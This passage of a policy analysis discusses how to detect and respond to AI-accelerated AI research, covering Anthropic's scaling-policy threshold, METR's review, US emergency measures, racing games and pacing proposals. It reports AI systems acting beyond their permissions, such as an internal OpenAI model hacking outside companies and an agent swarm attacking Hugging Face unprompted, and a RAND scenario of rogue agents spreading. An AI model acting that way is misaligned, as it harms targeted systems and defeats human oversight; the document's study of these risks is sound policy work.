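Anthropic made this change to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose easy improvements run out, so that without AI the company would advance at half its old rate, but AI doubles that rate. Overall progress is then no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might keep canceling out. It wants the threshold to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and it admits that this has been hard to define in practice.

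The exclusion makes sense if speed is the only danger. But the CSET workshop described another danger, that people stop understanding and controlling the research as AI takes it over. This could happen in a company progressing at its usual rate.

### From a promise to pause to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's earlier policy required a stronger response. Semafor describes it as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training if AI reached a certain level, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that policy's threshold for AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

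Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the most significant update yet. Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

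The July definition took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next Risk Report (15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic published the report on 14 August and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than in February, because the best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI below twofold. Its private estimate was only just below two.

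Anthropic's published estimate then rose from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. According to Cotra, Anthropic warned in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public.

On 5 November METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra went further the next day and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

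The public first learned that an outside reviewer disagreed about the July models from METR's review, which came 113 days after the cut-off date. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made more progress in those 113 days than it used to make in seven months. The policy requires a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

### What a crossing would require

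Declaring the threshold crossed would commit Anthropic to fairly little. If the Risk Report on models that cross it has significant redactions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. METR had done much of this review for the section on automated research before Anthropic declared any crossing.

The policy requires Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations:

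- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay as needed until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors are demonstrably safe.** If every competitor at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic must match their precautions and delay until it does.

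Neither situation seems to hold in late 2026. OpenAI's best public model roughly ties with Anthropic's on the Epoch index, which makes a clear lead hard to show. Strong evidence about every competitor's safety would be at least as hard to get. Anthropic can still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so if that would make its models safer.

The policy also recommends much stricter precautions for the whole industry at this level of AI, including security against the most capable governments and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these on its own. Its own plans are more modest, such as keeping complete logs of internal AI development and testing its models for dangerous goals.

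The policy does not require Anthropic to tell a government that it has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer must send each Risk Report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. For biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, Anthropic promises to share recommendations for detection and response with policymakers. Laws such as California's SB 53 may create separate duties, which Anthropic handles in other documents. Google DeepMind goes slightly further in its 2025 framework, where it says it aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

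The clearest official notice was therefore the S-1, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC is responsible for seeing that investors have accurate information, not for deciding what faster AI research means for national security.

### Why one estimate produced two answers

Anthropic and METR had fairly similar estimates and differed mostly in how much certainty they thought a crossing required. METR's main estimate for October was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If 1.9 is the median, this implies roughly a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2, which makes a crossing plausible but not more likely than not. The policy requires a "plausible" link to automation but doesn't specify how probable the doubling itself must be. These figures would have met a trigger set at a 30% chance of a doubling, but not one set at 50%.

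The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's score rose by about 15 points a year. AP (2026) reported the result as a doubling compared with a year ago. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than the average. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have exaggerated the later increase. If Anthropic's best three-generation run had reached 18 points a year, for example, its recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

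The comparison with progress expected without AI also favors Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Other factors alone would then have raised progress to 1.18 times its old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and AI would have raised it from there to 1.9 times, a 1.6-fold increase that is well short of a doubling. On a strict reading of the July policy, Anthropic had a better case than the headline figure alone would give it. It could also argue that the steady rate since the jump in late 2025 is not evidence of further acceleration.

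On the other side, AI may already have been helping during 2025, which would make METR's baseline too high. METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so Anthropic would meet the condition on speed as soon as it expected a doubling, even before measuring one. The phrase "may imminently meet" comes close to stating such an expectation but does not.

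Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final judgment on these questions. They also propose changes to the definition, which the board approves. The responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder of the company, which was preparing to sell shares in November. This could push the judgment either way, since announcing that the threshold had been crossed might attract investors as well as regulators. As a check, the policy requires that at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and the Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer. But none of these people can overrule the finding on the threshold. Even if the July revision was justified, a government could not rely on a trigger whose definition the company can change a week before the measurement.

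McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company has a serious reason for them, because publishing the evidence for an acceleration could help spread it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a good deal in August, some of it alarming.

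### Proposals for firmer lines

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when AI led 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. OpenAI publishes similar figures. Neither company has said what value would lead it to limit anything, so more data would not by itself create a trigger.

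Some researchers doubt that a good limit exists. Bodkin and colleagues quote one of 25 researchers surveyed, who thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's experience supports this view, since the company had to revise its definition twice in five months. Three proposals are meant to avoid the problem by measuring something other than the rate of progress.

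*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds, following a workshop with 20 experts from several countries. A company reaches the lower one, at which AI automates most research, when losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. A company can check this by asking its staff, without a historical baseline. OpenAI may be near this threshold or past it, since its median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount just to avoid going back to an older model. However, these answers are opinions, and staff have misjudged AI's usefulness before.

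The higher threshold concerns AI agents that could quickly (for example, within a year) improve themselves or other systems to the point of catastrophe, meaning the disruption of key government institutions or tens of millions of deaths. The agents would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run. By this point, Clymer and colleagues want companies to be promptly reporting to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. Anthropic's policy does not require this. Nobody could safely test for this threshold by letting the agents try, and Clymer and colleagues describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They also warn that most of the safety practices take more than two years to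 prepare, so even if companies had started when the paper came out, most would not be ready until after April 2027.

A threshold could also depend on how a company configures its AI development, the approach Jackson explores for the Institute for Security and Technology. For example, it could cover any AI system that can start a large training run without human approval. An inspector could check this from the company's permission settings, without estimating any rate of progress. But companies could keep a nominal human approval step even when the person approving no longer understood the work.

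Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would address this weakness. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would have to thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and how they carried out the work. They would not have to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior, which nobody in the industry fully understands. If they failed, work on that piece would stop, along with any release that depends on it, until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release and force it to withdraw affected releases.

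This is the only one of the three proposals that ties a test to an automatic consequence. It would need auditors with deep access to the companies, but it doesn't require any company to grant that access. It would also give little warning of an acceleration, because a company whose researchers understood all of their work could pass every audit while its pace of progress doubled.

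## Moving to an emergency footing: measures and how long they take

On an emergency footing, a government would try to find out what was happening inside the AI companies and to limit the danger. At a minimum, it would need access to company data, protection for model weights (the files that contain a trained model), extra specialists, stronger cyber defense, a clear decision-making chain, and some authority over training or deployment. The table shows where the United States stands on each in December 2026.

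| Measure | Existing authority | Time needed | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to company data | Voluntary agreements; possibly the Defense Production Act | About 11 weeks for METR's voluntary assessment of Anthropic; longer for a new reporting rule | Yes, but not a leak of what officials learn |
| Protection of model weights | Voluntary partnerships with companies | 120 days to set up partnerships; longer to build secure facilities | Yes, but not a theft that happens first |
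| Extra specialists | Three fast hiring routes | 3 to 6 months, and up to a year or more for a high-level clearance | Yes, because appointments are temporary |
| Cyber defense | Binding directives for civilian agencies; voluntary work with companies | 30 days to start; longer to fix what it finds | Yes, though most fixes are worth keeping |
| Chain of decision | The president's control of the executive branch | Days to name a leader; months to agree on a plan | Yes |
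| Control of training or deployment | No clear authority; parts of several older laws | Perhaps days for an order, which a company could fight in court; more than a year for a new law | A pause, yes; a lead lost to a rival, perhaps not |

Some of these measures can overlap. Officials can strengthen networks while they recruit, but an outside expert cannot read classified evidence before getting a clearance. Hiring people and passing laws take longest, and a government can do much of both before any trigger occurs.

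### Access to company data

The US government mostly depends on companies to volunteer evidence about the pace of their research. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a scheme in which developers can give officials access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in the testing. In August it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

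Such tests do not show whether AI has sped up the research. METR took eleven weeks to estimate this at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. A government team starting from nothing would probably need about as long.

To compel disclosure, officials would probably turn to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an August report from the Institute for Progress, recounts that the government used the Act in January 2024 to gather information privately from AI developers. In September 2024 the government proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but it never finished the rule. President Biden's order requiring such reports no longer applies. According to Lawfare, the Act's most recent extension ran only through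 September 2026, so any plan to use it after that depends on Congress having renewed it.

Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model in internal use reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on any internal model that, unprompted, has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, though it's unclear what the government would do with the report.

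As the report describes them, neither bill would require companies to hand over the figures needed to calculate an acceleration factor. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish these figures but do not recommend a legal mandate. They would also place specialists from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, inside the companies. Specialists who already knew a company's data could probably answer an urgent question much faster than a team that arrived after a warning.

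### Protecting models and networks

If AI is speeding up research at one company, that company's models become much more valuable to steal. A rival that copied the weights could use them in its own research, and no later security measure would get them back, so protection is worth more before a trigger is met than after.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing companies. These could include sharing intelligence on threats, helping to vet personnel, and improving the physical and cyber security of data centers. The deadline passed by late October. Partnerships are only a start, because companies can't quickly meet a security standard that hasn't been written. In August, Fist and colleagues were still urging the government to establish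 agreed guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

Cyber defense can begin sooner. The June order gave officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities, checks them and coordinates the fixes. It also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems. Private operators of power grids, banks and hospitals take part voluntarily.

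Early access to a new model lets defenders find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have the model. The repaired software is safer even if the alarm turns out to be false. Fist and colleagues think this head start is much harder to achieve in biology, which has no simple equivalent of a software patch. Preparation also makes the response much faster. After the cryptography discoveries of December 2026, the NSA could simply ask for an existing plan to go faster.

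### Finding specialists in time

Most of the people who could help in an AI emergency do not work for the government. In its 2025 study *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI found that the government's experts work in small, overextended teams, while companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. Employing hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries would be extremely expensive, so the institute looked for ways to bring in outsiders at short notice.

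It identified three promising hiring routes, and even these routinely take three to six months. Each also has a serious limit:

- Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let an agency share the cost with the expert's employer, but for-profit companies cannot take part. This rules out staff on loan from the leading AI companies.
- Expert and consultant appointments are open to people from companies, but appointees may not do work that regular employees already do.
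- Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but have no cost-sharing, so recruits from AI companies may face a large pay cut.

Security clearances can take longer than hiring. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Many of these clearances are open only to US citizens, which excludes a significant part of the AI workforce, and rules on past drug use may deter others.

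These delays are long compared with the pace of AI progress. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, AI will be able to complete tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after a year. The situation could be very different by the time an expert who began the process on the day a trigger fired arrives.

Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle, because many experts hold stock options and having to sell them for a few months of public service is unattractive. This problem is probably growing, since Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

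The institute's most ambitious remedy is a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances and train together. It also suggests keeping contractors on retainer and using interim clearances more often. The aim is to mobilize people within days or weeks. NSPM-11 required officials to start work on a similar reserve within 120 days but set no date for having one ready. Until the reserve exists, anyone designing a trigger should assume that new specialists will take months to arrive.

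### Who decides, and what they could order

A president can very quickly put someone in charge of an AI emergency, but that person also needs advice that other officials trust. Fist and colleagues want the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the central source of expertise and a direct line from it to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. They recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year, which the Institute for Progress has previously paired with a staff of 184, and expect managing a response to automated research to take substantially more.

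The administration has given the leading roles to security officials. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough for the early-access scheme, and the director of national intelligence chairs the new AI task force. Both have secure facilities and staff with clearances, which would help in a crisis. But no public document specifies which of them would act if a company reported that its research had sharply accelerated.

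Officials might also have little power to act. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation. They thought existing laws might achieve some of the same goals, and counted the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the particularly promising ones. Export controls and the emergency economic powers mainly concern dealings with foreigners, so they would suit a ban on sending model weights or chips abroad better than a limit on research in California.

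The Defense Production Act applies to domestic companies, but Lawfare describes its core powers as written for steel mills and tank factories and poorly suited to a dispute about AI safeguards. There is precedent for using the Act to require a company to report on its training, but an order to stop training would probably be much harder to defend, because the Act is usually used to get companies to produce things.

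A president can immediately order federal agencies to stop using a company's products. Trump did this in February 2026 after Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow unconditional military use of its models (Business Today, 2026). Such an order costs the company revenue but does not slow its research. In an emergency it could even backfire, because officials would need to understand the models they had just stopped using.

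### A plan to redirect research

Fist and colleagues propose a response designed for automated research, called pacing. The government and companies would first specify which automated research activities could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage the company to move computing power and staff to other work. Some of these resources could go to running existing models for customers or building new applications, and the rest to making further automation safer or helping society withstand its effects.

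This would be easier to reverse than a shutdown, and a false alarm would do less damage, because the company would keep its staff, its chips and much of its income. The weakness is enforcement. Fist and colleagues speak of incentives rather than orders, and a company that believed it was about to pull far ahead of its competitors might not respond to any incentive a government could offer.

Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write guidelines in advance, with input from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the human oversight required during automated research, and how to reallocate resources without ruining the companies. A threshold could be, for example, a given rate of improvement between models, or an AI system finding an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. Fist and colleagues do not think automation already justifies carrying out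 such a plan. They think the plan is mainly useful for making government and industry think through what they would do the day after an explosive gain in capability.

### RAND's Day After exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise that rehearses such a day, each with a different group. Each exercise in the series has 10 to 16 participants, chosen for their careers, knowledge and experience of institutions. In these runs, they played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation.

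The scenario, called Robot Insurgency, has two turns. In the first, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government struggles to work out who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, damaging economies and armed forces, and their motives are unknown. In each turn, the participants discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their staff and recommend a course of action to the president.

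The participants favored very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to attribute an attack quickly. A government facing an acceleration would similarly struggle to work out its cause.

Participants also felt they lacked most of what they needed. They wanted specialists who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI system, and many noted that such people work mostly in the private sector. They also wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They indicated that the United States had neither developed such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. Many thought that if rogue AI agents had already spread as widely as in the second turn, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

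An exercise like this is useful for finding missing capabilities and overlooked questions. When several groups independently ask for the same thing, planners have a reason to investigate it. But the exercise can't show how likely the scenario is or whether the recommended response would work. It also can't measure response time, because a week of events passes between two conversations and no one has to hire an expert or obtain a warrant. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across more runs before judging which policies are best.

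The scenario also starts too late to test a trigger for automated research. Participants face an attack already under way, so they never have to decide whether a warning is strong enough to act on. An exercise that opened with METR's estimate for Anthropic, including its wide uncertainty range and the missing evidence, would be a harder and more relevant test, because participants would have to choose between acting on an estimate that might be wrong and waiting for another.

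### What the US government did in 2026

The administration's response grew quickly after the summer, mostly through voluntary arrangements. In early August it was working with AI companies on safety measures it had not made public, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.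 The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In an executive order on terminology signed the same day, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force followed, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October that it would have 120 days to analyze AI's risks and opportunities. It first acted before its first official meeting, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that late notification of such incidents "will not be tolerated". One of its vice chairs, defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems, according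 to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, so they end on 12 February 2027. The AI Futures Project's full model, matched to METR's estimate, puts the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the same month. This is one of the earliest forecasts, but the comparison shows how much of the warning time a government can spend deciding what to do.

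The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The list does not mention automated research, though it could come under the third area.

The accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. If the companies meet these dates, hiring an auditor will have taken them three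 months from signing the accord, and the audits themselves have no deadline.

| Step | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The NSA director finds that a model passes a classified threshold for cyber capability | The developer may give the government early access |
| NSPM-11, June | Calendar deadlines | Agencies build partnerships, plans and a reserve of experts |
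| Safety measures discussed in August | Not public | Not public |
| Accord, 29 September | Nothing; the commitments apply all the time | Companies monitor and audit their models |
| Planned reporting system | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | The government receives an early warning |
| White House deadlines, 3 December | Calendar deadlines | Companies hire auditors and set internal standards |

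None of the public measures ties an action to a sign that AI research is accelerating. The June order comes closest in form, because it links a threshold to a named decision-maker and action. But its threshold concerns hacking ability, and the government's 30 days of access come just before release. A company could use a model in its own research for months, or never release it, without giving the government access. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, so a secret trigger is possible. Such a trigger could guide officials, but companies and rivals could not adjust their behavior to a threshold they did not know about.

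### Voluntary commitments or law

The administration's main argument against binding rules is that they would slow American companies. In the Federal Register text of the June order, Trump attributes the country's lead in AI to its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. When the White House announced the accord, the vice president defended working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

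This approach has some practical strengths. Companies understand their own models best, and six competitors accepted common commitments without waiting for Congress. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, by comparison, was still a bill in August 2026, fifteen months after its introduction. The accord also leaves room for later laws.

Self-policing is most likely to fail in an emergency, because a company whose research is accelerating has the most to lose by slowing down. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

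Measures that need only a president's signature are also easy to undo. Trump rescinded a Biden-era national security memorandum on AI and replaced it with NSPM-11, which a later president could also rescind. Congress can give emergency powers a firmer basis, but an AI emergency would involve intelligence, commerce and the armed forces, which separate committees would normally handle.

This is a good reason for the joint select committee that the Center for American Progress has proposed. Members of both chambers could examine the whole problem together and draft one set of powers. The committee could also read the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic removed, if Congress let it issue subpoenas and hear classified evidence. But a new committee would need months to hire staff and hold hearings, so it would be of little use if Congress created it only after a trigger had occurred.

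Congress could meet part of the administration's objection by passing powers that take effect only if a named official finds that research has crossed a threshold, and that expire after a fixed period unless Congress renews them. Companies would then face no new limits while progress continued at its ordinary pace. They would probably still object to reporting requirements, since the official would need regular access to their data to make such a finding.

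## Seeking agreement with rivals when research accelerates

To slow AI research worldwide, a government needs its rivals to slow down too. Faster research makes an agreement more valuable to everyone but harder to reach.

Rivals share an interest in agreement because an AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm every country, and faster research leaves less time to correct a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought a slowdown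 in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

The opposing argument is that acceleration raises the value of being ahead. If research runs twice as fast, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before. Negotiators also have less time, and the leader gives up more by stopping. Martin describes the leading companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, and AI stocks fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

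### When racing pays better than agreeing

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, presents a simple model of this choice. Two countries each choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

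If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious therefore gains

reward for racing = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and pays c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that the reward for racing is 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

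| This country's choice | c = 10, rival cautious | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 30, rival cautious | c = 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

When the danger is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious is unlikely to hold. When the danger is 30, each country does best by copying its rival. This is a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when the danger, c, exceeds the reward for racing, which is 20 in this example.

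Even in the more dangerous case, a country has to trust its rival, although an agreement requires less trust as the danger grows. Under these payoffs, caution is the better choice only if the probability that the rival is cautious exceeds the reward for racing divided by c. With c at 30, a country needs to be more than 67% sure that its rival will be cautious. If c were 100, it would need to be only 20% sure.

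Both countries also have to see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share the same estimates. If one country believes that c is 30 and the other believes that it is 10, the second will accelerate, and the first then does better by accelerating too.

Faster research would probably raise the perceived danger, c, which favors agreement. But it could also raise the value of coming first, A, and lower x by making it harder for a cautious country to keep up. If A rose to 200 and x fell to 0.1, the reward for racing would be 72, and a danger of 30 would no longer make caution stable. Acceleration therefore helps an agreement if the perceived danger grows faster than the perceived reward for racing, and hurts it if the reward grows faster.

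The model treats the two countries as equals, but a country that is ahead has less to gain from an agreement. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning a race, and an agreement would even the odds. With the original values of A and B, the leader expects 84 minus c from racing and 60 from the agreement, so it should sign only if it thinks c is above 24. The country behind expects 36 minus c from racing, so it should sign at any level of danger. An acceleration that widens the lead makes the leader even harder to persuade.

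### Less future to protect

Countries choose repeatedly rather than once, and Abraham and colleagues extend the model to cover this. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI. Until someone does, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress. If both are cautious, each earns C. A country that accelerates alone earns F. When countries commit to one policy until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable if

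((1 − p) / p) × (reward for racing − c) < C − F

In the first case above, the reward is 20 and the danger is 10. If there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, caution has to earn about 1.1 points more per round than acceleration. If that chance is 50%, caution has to earn 10 points more. As AGI gets closer, the interim returns have less time to add up and the reward matters more.

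Companies may not earn more by being cautious. The fall in AI stocks suggests that investors expect slower development to cost the companies money. If it does, C is smaller than F, and the condition fails whenever the reward for racing exceeds the danger.

Countries can do better if they respond to each other's past behavior. Under one such strategy, both stay cautious until either accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain an agreement as long as each country can detect the other's violations, AGI still seems fairly distant, and both are better off in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration.

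### What the parties would limit

An agreement could cap AI capabilities, slow their improvement, or make companies wait before using a new model in their own AI research.

| Limit | What inspectors would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capability | The ability of every new model, including unreleased ones | Choosing a test that companies cannot game |
| Slower pace | The change in ability over time, compared with an agreed earlier rate | No test has equal units, so the parties may dispute the rate |
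| Delay before research use | Which models a company uses in its research, and from what date | Internal use is easy to hide |

Delaying the use of better software slows the feedback loop directly. In the earlier example, where each doubling took less time than the last, software became 16 times better in about 13 months. If a company had to wait three months after each doubling before using the better software, and made no progress while waiting, the same improvement would take about 22 months. In practice, the company would keep working with its older model, so the delay would add less than nine months. But the waiting period would not shrink as AI got faster, so each round would still take at least three months.

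Amodei's plan concentrates on pace. He does not propose to halt training or technical progress, and he lists three steps that need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
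2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible US legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This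 matters for setting a limit because the right pace depends on how long the safety work will take.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

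OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The measure is attractive because a computer can calculate it for any language model without human graders or tasks that soon become too easy.

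Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. This last objection is the most serious for a government worried about automated research, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at coding and mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving the skills that speed up its research. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, but a cap based on it alone would be inadequate.

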